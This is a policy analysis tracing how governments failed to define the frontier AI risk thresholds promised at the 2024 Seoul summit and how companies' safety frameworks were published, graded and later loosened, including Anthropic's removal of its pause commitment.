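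The sceptical argument is that signatories get good publicity on the day they sign but only have to comply later, if at all. The UK presented the ministers' plan as more of an achievement than the text supported. The companies gained too. The UK Government wrote in its press release that leading developers would now publish safety frameworks "unless they have already done so". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could therefore take credit for frameworks they already had, and the other 13 companies had until the following February to write theirs.

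Governments would sign the same vague text whether they really didn't know where to set a limit or mainly wanted the credit, so the evidence has to come from what they did before and after signing. If they didn't know, they would pay for research, appoint someone to turn the results into a proposal, and perhaps adopt a provisional limit in the meantime. They would have little reason to do any of this if they mainly wanted the credit.

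The governments did invest in research. They commissioned the scientific report, and several set up AI safety institutes. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had joined the UK and the United States in announcing one, and ten countries and the EU had agreed that their institutes would cooperate. But the ministers appointed nobody to draft the thresholds and adopted no provisional ones. The governments seem to have sincerely wanted to learn about the risks, but to have been much less interested in being bound by what they learned.

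For the companies, the frameworks are a better test, because three of them had written one by May 2024, which showed that developers didn't have to wait for more science. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that eight of the 20 eventual signatories had still failed to publish a framework, including all three from China. Scientific uncertainty is a poor excuse for them, although a small company might also have lacked the staff or fallen behind the frontier. The other twelve did publish, which counts against the idea that the exercise was only for show.

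The companies' public deadline also counts against the sceptical reading. A company that wanted only publicity would have done better to promise a framework "in due course", because a date gives journalists an occasion to ask for it. The governments took less of a risk, because they stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals, which nobody had to publish. The sceptical reading therefore fits the governments' text better than the companies' pledge, but it remains an inference about motives. No signatory wrote that postponement was convenient, though they would be unlikely to say so even if it were.

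### What researchers expected of Paris

Some researchers took the ministers' plan at face value. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which discusses the Paris summit as a future event, says a key next step is for states to define risk thresholds, as they had "agreed in Seoul". It also expects states to agree on how to respond when a model reaches each threshold, which the ministers had not planned to do. The summit series seemed a "natural venue" for such agreements. On the French side, Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for the summit, had also called for a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

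Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which worked closely with the UK's AI Safety Institute, had more modest hopes. *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, written by Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues before the Seoul summit, said the summit should make the need for progress clear, show what had happened since Bletchley Park and begin a long-term roadmap for the series.

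By January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, several of the same researchers were mainly worried about preserving what the series already had. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wanted Paris to secure the future of the series, bring in senior officials from the United States and China, and show progress on earlier promises. They argued that "simply locking in previous commitments may be more important than further strengthening them". They feared that asking for too much would drive participants away, and nobody knew how the incoming Trump administration would approach AI safety abroad.

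Dennis and colleagues listed three earlier initiatives that needed progress updates in Paris: the company commitments, the scientific report and the network of AI safety institutes. They did not include the governments' plan for thresholds. They did not explain why, but they may have considered it too tentative to count as a core commitment. The company commitments had received much more attention than that plan. In November 2024, GovAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a conference at which companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks.

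Writing two weeks before the summit, Singer also hoped that more Chinese developers would sign the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks alongside Western ones. He thought an agreement between the American and Chinese governments was unlikely, but that companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments were ready to build something permanent.

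## What became of the governments' promise to define risk thresholds?

The governments never defined the thresholds. There is no public record of any signatory of the Seoul Ministerial Statement proposing shared thresholds before or at the Paris summit, and the declarations from Paris and New Delhi do not mention thresholds. Officials may have circulated drafts in private, which paragraph W3 would have allowed. Outside the negotiations, experts spent part of 2024 working out what a good threshold would look like, and a think tank wrote a proposal that governments could have adopted in Paris.

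### What experts wanted from a threshold

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, did the most systematic work on thresholds. In July 2024 it opened a public consultation with a call for responses, *Seeking your views*, that asked whether limits based on computing power were appropriate, what other kinds might be valuable, and what developers should have to do when a system exceeds one. Only 45 people took part, so a survey of 166 experts that autumn is more informative. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both.

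The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56 on average), and nearly as strongly that thresholds should be enforceable (1.46). They disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). They disagreed much less with letting governments set them alone (−0.42). The experts wanted nearly the opposite of the Seoul commitments that the companies had signed a few months earlier, under which each company sets its own thresholds and no outsider has the job of checking them.

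They agreed much less about what a threshold should contain. They were split on whether to base any thresholds on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. They were almost as divided on whether crossing a capability threshold should determine if a company pauses development. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Most thought a company should disclose a breach, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

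Private-sector respondents were less keen on outside oversight. On average, they gave a rating of 0.5 to the statement that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, while other respondents gave it 1.33.

Government drafters could have learned a lot from these answers, especially about which terms would be easy to agree on. But Schuett and colleagues did not propose a threshold, and their paper came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. They also acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds were.

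The Paris organisers had a forum that might have drafted the thresholds, but they used it for a different subject. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe a working group that they chaired for India and France. It included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, and met for seven months. The members mapped the whole field of AI governance, from technical standards to safety frameworks. Their talks on making different countries' standards and policies compatible were "inconclusive", and the published conclusions do not mention thresholds. They also compiled a review of existing initiatives but did not publish it, because the rapporteurs had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check what each organisation had reported about itself.

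### The Centre for Future Generations' proposal

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started from the ministers' plan in *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations for the Paris summit. In it, Bengüsu Özcan asked governments to agree that the world needs standard thresholds, adopt interim ones immediately, settle on common definitions of terms such as "frontier AI", and create national regulators to apply international safety standards.

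The interim thresholds were the most useful part of the proposal. Özcan argued that reasonable but imperfect limits would protect the public better than waiting for certainty with no standards in place. There was a precedent in radiology and food safety, where experts set provisional limits by consensus when they lack experimental data. For AI, the warning signs would be a model's ability to help with biological synthesis, replicate itself, or alter and improve its own code. These would be combined with an upper limit on training compute, for which governments could start from figures already in use, 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> in an American executive order. Specialists would later replace the descriptions of the warning signs with measurable benchmarks where they could, and the summits would revise the thresholds regularly.

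These interim thresholds would have given W3 the default term it lacked, but the draft had weaknesses. Helping with biological synthesis is no easier to define than the ministers' "meaningfully assist", and a compute limit soon goes out of date as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. Özcan also wanted countries to promise national regulators by the end of 2025, far more than the ministers had planned in Seoul. But governments could have adopted the interim thresholds without the regulators. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a similar appeal from January 2025, in which The Future Society, another non-profit, and its partners called for concrete thresholds to supplement the companies' voluntary pledges.

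None of CFG's four points made it into the Paris statement.

### Two hours in Palaiseau

The closest thing to an official discussion of the ministers' plan was a two-hour session on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, at an engineering school in Palaiseau, outside Paris. The OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran it as an official side event. The programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ambition that 27 countries and the EU had agreed on in Seoul, and gives the session's aim as greater international consensus on assessing risk. The speakers included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the UK institute, along with specialists in nuclear safety and aerospace.

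*Insights from the AI Action Summit*, a summary on the OECD's AI website, shows that the discussion was still at an early stage. Participants explained that the numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power are hard to copy because frontier models are new, keep changing, can be used for almost anything, and have few past accidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Participants noticed some convergence among AI developers, who often set thresholds for the same three dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously), though some warned that this could be groupthink.

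The organisers listed open questions, including how to measure each kind of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. They invited researchers working on these problems to get in touch. Three days before the ministers' deadline, they wrote that the discussions had "started this urgent process" of setting thresholds together with developers, civil society and the public.

The session also came too late to influence the summit's final statement. All the EU delegations had voted to endorse it by the previous evening, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The version the Council sent them on the day of the session, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differed only by "a minor update in the title".

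### A wider summit under a new name

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli, interprets the summit's change of name from "safety" to "action" as a turn towards AI adoption. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism, and the main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. The ministers in Seoul could foresee at least some of this when they left the thresholds to the next summit, since they already called it the "AI Action Summit in France" in W3.

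The summit was also much larger than the one at Bletchley Park, where the UK had capped attendance at 100 people. France welcomed more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. Caroli thinks the larger size made consensus much harder but helped France attract investors. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), which is separate from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, has one paragraph on the earlier summits. The signatories "commend" the meetings at Bletchley Park and in Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". To note a commitment is to acknowledge it without endorsing it or checking whether anyone has kept it. The signatories then promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks to "information integrity", which in practice means false or manipulated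 content. They did not mention biological weapons, loss of human control or the ministers' plan for thresholds.

The governments didn't set a new deadline for defining thresholds either. In the Paris statement, they listed several later events at which to follow up on their commitments, including a summit in Kigali and a UN conference on the benefits of AI, but they didn't assign the work on thresholds to any of them. Twenty-one of the 27 countries that had signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement also signed the Paris statement, as did the EU. None of them publicly objected to the omission.

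Discussion of severe risks took place at the edges of the summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the London defence think tank RUSI, says that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. According to Caroli, no company presented its framework at the main event. The organisers put the discussion of the International AI Safety Report in what Ó hÉigeartaigh calls "a back room".

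Still, shortly before the summit, Bengio's team published the final edition of the scientific report he chaired, as the ministers had hoped in Seoul. The report had its own writing team and secretariat, so France could give it a poor room but could not stop Bengio from finishing it. Defining the thresholds, however, required the host to find a drafter, make time for negotiations and add the result to the final statement, and France had never promised to do any of this.

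The comparison is imperfect because scientists can publish a report that governments dislike, while a shared threshold needs the governments' consent. A more committed host might also have failed, especially after the administration in Washington changed three weeks before the summit. But French officials had been planning a broader agenda since the previous spring, so American politics cannot fully explain the failure.

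### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The UK and the United States, the two governments that had done most to build up testing of frontier models, both refused to sign the Paris statement. The UK complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". A threshold for AI help with biological weapons would have answered part of that complaint, but the UK did not mention thresholds and had not published a proposal for one. In *The Paris AI Summit*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green suspect other motives. They think the UK wanted to stay close to the United States and preferred less cautious regulation than the EU's.

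The United States had nearly opposite objections. Caroli reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Times, cited by Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported that American officials had insisted that the text leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text leaves out existential risk but covers the other two. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

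So neither the UK nor the United States refused in protest at the missing thresholds. Including them might have made the text more attractive to the UK but even less attractive to the United States.

Both governments soon changed the institutes that might have done the technical work. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) describe these changes as part of a wider change of approach. The institutes still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the governments kept some of the expertise needed to define thresholds.

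### Failure, or a welcome change of subject?

Many people who worked on AI safety were dismayed. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argues that governments had promised concrete thresholds in Seoul and that the Paris summit "ignored them entirely". The AI researcher Stuart Russell told Transformer that leaving catastrophic risks out of the summit's statement was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". An opinion column in India's Deccan Herald, *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, called for clearer capability thresholds to trigger further audits, and a deadline for binding international law.

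Transformer's charge fairly describes the leaders' statement, but it overstates what the ministers had promised, which was only to work on proposals. It also leaves out the session in Palaiseau, though two hours at a side event hardly amount to the collaboration the ministers had planned.

Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", a phrase the press attributed to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company wanted governments to make developers be open about their safety plans and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, including through outside evaluators. It did not ask for shared government thresholds. It also called for democracies to keep their lead in AI, which would have been an awkward subject at a summit China attended.

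Ó hÉigeartaigh was equally harsh about the event, writing that the organisers had "excised" the discussion of risk. But he advised against trying to steer the next summit back to the aims of Bletchley Park. He thought a meeting covering extreme risks, economic growth and social inequality would make little progress on any of them, and that the most dangerous models needed a separate process with technical and security experts. On that view, the ministers were wrong to leave the thresholds to a general summit.

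Others welcomed the change of subject. Tasioulas and colleagues called it a "welcome shift" away from existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. They also had some sympathy with Vance's argument that large companies may call for safety rules to keep out competitors, but doubted that his administration would do much to promote competition. An analysis published by eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes digital trade in developing countries, called the summit a success that had brought "much-needed clarity" to the debate.

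Tasioulas and colleagues also used the phrase "missed opportunity", in their subtitle, but they meant that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation. Anthropic was mainly worried that governments were moving too slowly on the risks.

The disagreement is largely about priorities. People who think catastrophic risks are remote, or that discussing them distracts from harms people already suffer, will be glad that world leaders spent two days on something else. That is a reason for governments to drop the thresholds openly, but neither Tasioulas and colleagues nor the eTrade for all analysis argues that governments should announce a plan, let its deadline pass and never explain what happened.

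### New Delhi

Some European officials told Caroli that they were thinking of asking for no more summits because the one in Paris had achieved so little. India went ahead with the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It was the first host from the Global South, and it wanted to discuss how people in poorer countries could use AI and share in the benefits.

India had signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement and co-chaired the Paris summit, so it knew about the unfinished plan. But the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not mention thresholds, risk or any of the earlier summits. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. A draft from nine days before the declaration, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026),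 is almost identical and does not mention thresholds either, so the negotiators do not seem to have cut them at the last minute.

In the closest passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. They also welcome a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. According to Singh and colleagues, the working group on trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which appears to be the same project. The commons could help more countries test models, but somebody would still have to decide which benchmark scores indicate that a model is too dangerous.

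Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, also made new pledges by signing the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to help researchers study AI's effects on jobs and productivity by publishing anonymised statistics on how people use their models. They also agreed to test their models better in different languages and cultures, especially languages that developers have neglected.

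Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the two pledges under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". That overstates them, since neither concerns severe risks or limits what a company may release. They still have value. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the pledge on languages the first of its kind and credit it to years of research and advocacy. Testing in more languages might also reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in other languages.

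#### The American position

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported, and he warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented this position as part of helping allies build their own AI.

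Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that Kratsios also called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said that the administration was working with Congress on a national policy. He did not mention the thresholds, but a limit that many governments agreed on together would very likely count as global governance in his sense. The United States had signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement under President Biden. American companies develop many of the most advanced models, so shared thresholds without American support would apply to far fewer of those models.

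The United States nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did the UK, China and Russia. Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing very different views of AI. That took diplomatic skill, but the declaration was also easy to endorse because it respects "national sovereignty", describes most of its initiatives as voluntary and gives no government a task with a deadline.

#### How many governments endorsed the declaration?

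Published counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers range from 88 to 94, mostly because governments kept joining after the summit. India's IT minister announced 88 on 21 February, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 by 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. A copy of the declaration on an Indian embassy's website lists 89, including Bangladesh but not the other two.

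Some writers also count the endorsers differently. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) lists 89 countries and the EU, which matches the 91 if we add the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that also endorsed the text. Singh and colleagues count 94 endorsers by the end of April, made up of 92 countries and the same two organisations, although another essay in their collection gives "over ninety-two" for countries and organisations together.

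By any of these counts, it was the most widely endorsed text of the summit series. At least 25 of the 27 countries that had planned in Seoul to identify thresholds endorsed it.

### What Geneva inherits

Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported that the Swiss government set out the broad outline of the Geneva summit in August 2026, ten months ahead. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration, from the previous two summits, left the thresholds for a later summit to settle, so they will return in Geneva only if Switzerland or another government raises them.

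Singh and colleagues suggest that the Swiss work out what "secure" and "trustworthy" AI should mean in practice and develop norms that countries could comply with. They also suggest that the Swiss open talks on an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models independently for countries and start-ups that cannot afford to do so. It could measure whether a model had crossed a threshold, though governments would still have to agree on what that threshold was. Singh and colleagues think the leading AI powers have little interest in a global watchdog like those for nuclear and chemical weapons.

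The search for thresholds has continued outside the summits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), published in September, traces it from the two Seoul texts to the companies' frameworks and to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign for clear and verifiable limits on unacceptable risks. It finds that thresholds are still defined largely in qualitative terms or by capabilities. More than two years after Seoul, researchers are still working on much the same problem that the ministers had hoped to make progress on in nine months.

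The plan ministers made at the AI Seoul Summit to develop proposals expired when the Paris summit opened. In paragraph 1.2 of their statement, the ministers also acknowledged their own role in identifying the point at which risks from frontier AI become severe. That paragraph has no deadline, and no government has publicly withdrawn from it. Switzerland, one of the signatories, could remind the others of the paragraph in Geneva, but Switzerland, like France and India before it, has never promised to finish the work.

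## Did the companies write the safety frameworks they promised?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have published a safety framework. Six have published nothing, and IBM and Samsung have published documents about something else. The companies did much better than the governments, which never produced a threshold. But the frameworks leave a lot undecided, especially about the most dangerous models, and several leading developers have since loosened theirs.

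### Who published, and when

The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. METR, the research group that first proposed safety frameworks, keeps a list of them, and its entry dated 8 February 2025 lists Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The entry is only a rough guide to who met the deadline, because METR may have edited it later and did not present the eight names as a complete list. Meta published its framework on 3 February. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI had only a draft, which it finished in August.

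METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in December 2025, accounts for all twenty signatories.

| | Original sixteen | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

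IBM summarised the AI governance practices it already had, and Samsung wrote a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

The total was still twelve in March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. Some of the companies without a framework could argue that they have fallen behind the frontier, but that would be difficult for Mistral, which the institute describes as Europe's top AI company.

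A company can also publish a framework and still not do everything it promised. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, assessed the sixteen original signatories on five components of the pledge in its *Seoul Tracker*. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten had fallen short on at least one component (The Midas Project, 2025). Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

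The ten included Mistral, which had published nothing, but also Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks. A company failed if it missed a single component, so the grades are more informative than the number of failures. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

### What the twelve frameworks contain

In December 2025, METR compared the twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve described safeguards for the models they release, some form of oversight, and a way of updating the framework. Only nine set capability thresholds; those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not.

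In Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Nine of the frameworks give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development, but only six companies wrote both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere wrote neither, and its framework is mainly about more familiar problems, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Cohere argued that studies of models acting or copying themselves autonomously lack mature methods, so it left those dangers out.

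Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, graded the frameworks, which METR did not do. They based 65 weighted criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups that count equally towards the total. A company could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and got 0% if its framework did not mention the matter. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria and another the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

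Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The other seven scored between 8% and 18%, with Cohere last. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what they call the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company score | Peer ceiling |
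|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Combining the best practices from all twelve frameworks would give an overall score of 54%, three times the median, which weakens the excuse that nobody knows how to write a better framework. The gap between the combined score and the median is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from banks and airlines. Seven of the frameworks do not mention internal audit of AI risks, and eight do not mention a senior executive in charge of those risks. Companies can't blame these omissions on the immaturity of AI science. They have a better excuse on risk analysis, where even the combined best practices score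 only 39%.

Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had published, and against a deliberately demanding standard, so the low scores don't measure how safe the companies are compared with an airline. A detailed framework would score well even if the company ignored it, and a short one would score badly even if the company's staff were careful. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a framework contained a threshold, but not whether the company had set it at a sensible level. Companies further from the frontier may be more willing to make ambitious promises, since they are less likely to have to keep them. That may help to explain why G42 came third. Another reason may be that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which Stelling and colleagues disclose.

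Measured against the Seoul pledge, the frameworks were weakest on how much risk a company would accept. All twelve scored below 25%. xAI's framework refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company said what probability of such a disaster it would tolerate, although one chance in ten and one in a million would call for very different safeguards. Most companies also did not explain phrases such as "meaningful uplift".

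One of OpenAI's thresholds shows that companies can be more exact. It covers AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. People could still disagree about what counts as a generation, but their disagreement would be about evidence.

### Terms left for a later version

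The companies were supposed to supply the details that the Seoul text had left open, but in many places they put them off again. Stelling and colleagues use the term "deferred specification" for this too, and find that companies often commit to developing safeguards without describing them in advance.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, listed four dangers and gave only "illustrative" capability levels for them. It promised to develop detailed tests before deploying a frontier coding model. OpenAI has two threshold levels, High and Critical. It described in detail how it would protect a High model from theft, but did not do the same for a Critical one. Google DeepMind set thresholds for models that might deceive their developers or resist control, but called them "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and did not tie them to any level of acceptable risk. It wrote that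 it was still researching what to do at the higher of these thresholds.

Magic's version is the easiest to hold the company to, because the tests come due at a recognisable moment. Google DeepMind gave no date or event by which it would finish its research. Safeguards are difficult to design for a model that nobody has built, and a detailed plan might turn out to be useless. But the gaps tend to be at the highest levels of capability, where the danger is greatest and where safeguards, or a pause, would cost the company most. A company that waits until a model reaches that level will have to choose its limits when it has the strongest commercial reason to choose lax ones.

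### If rivals do not hold to theirs

Several companies also left themselves room to relax their limits depending on what competitors do. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI has a similar clause. Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0 of its framework, which lets the company consider how much a release adds to the risk competitors have already created. Meta built the comparison into its threshold, which a model crosses only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

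To see how such clauses interact, suppose three companies each have a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. The first releases its model with weak safeguards. The second then removes some of its own safeguards, reasoning that its release adds little risk because anyone who wants that help can already get it. The third can do the same, citing the other two models. The second and third companies have followed their frameworks, but the public is exposed to three dangerous models.

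The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed limits could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. But the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model has no exception for what competitors do. The companies could add such an exception only because each writes its own thresholds.

Companies may also revise their frameworks if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from xAI and Google DeepMind and found several commitments that had been weakened without a clear justification. xAI's February 2025 draft set specific capability thresholds, committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, and promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August, xAI had removed the thresholds and the commitment to outside testing, and said only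 that it "may notify" law enforcement. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, and the model exceeded the February draft's thresholds in tests of its hacking ability.

Google DeepMind's changes were subtler. One of its thresholds had referred to AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. In the next version, the company removed the figure and the dates and compared the speed with "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils responsible for safety decisions with "appropriate governance function". Some of these edits may reflect lessons the company had learned, but outsiders can't tell without an explanation.

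### Anthropic's policy, from version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic has explained its changes much more fully, so its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best one for following a deferred term over time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them from 2026.

Anthropic built version 1.0 on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, the company would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but, as Anthropic (2026) later wrote, "intentionally left the later ASLs (ASL-4 and beyond) largely undefined". It hoped to define them once it knew more about such capable models.

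Version 2.0, from October 2024, was more flexible. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and would instead make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also allowed six months between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had led staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. According to Williams and Freund, the company also widened its exception for competitors' behaviour. Version 1.0 had allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it would then also press the American government to regulate.

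Anthropic originally set a deadline for the deferred levels. It committed to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so the ASL-4 tests would be due when it had a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped this commitment in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. The deadline would probably have arrived that May, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives the reason in its changelog. The company had found that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and thought it more practical to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It was still thinking about more dangerous models, since version 2.1 added new thresholds, including one for models that substantially help state weapons programmes. But after March 2025, no event obliged it to finish ASL-4,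 and it never did.

#### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The rewrite removed that description, and with it the implied promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry, one that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following unilaterally".

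Its main argument is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported.

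Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had been harder to use than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

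Finally, some of the safeguards Anthropic would have needed at higher levels may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

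In place of the old commitments, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The goals are explicitly not "hard commitments". In the reports, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risk.

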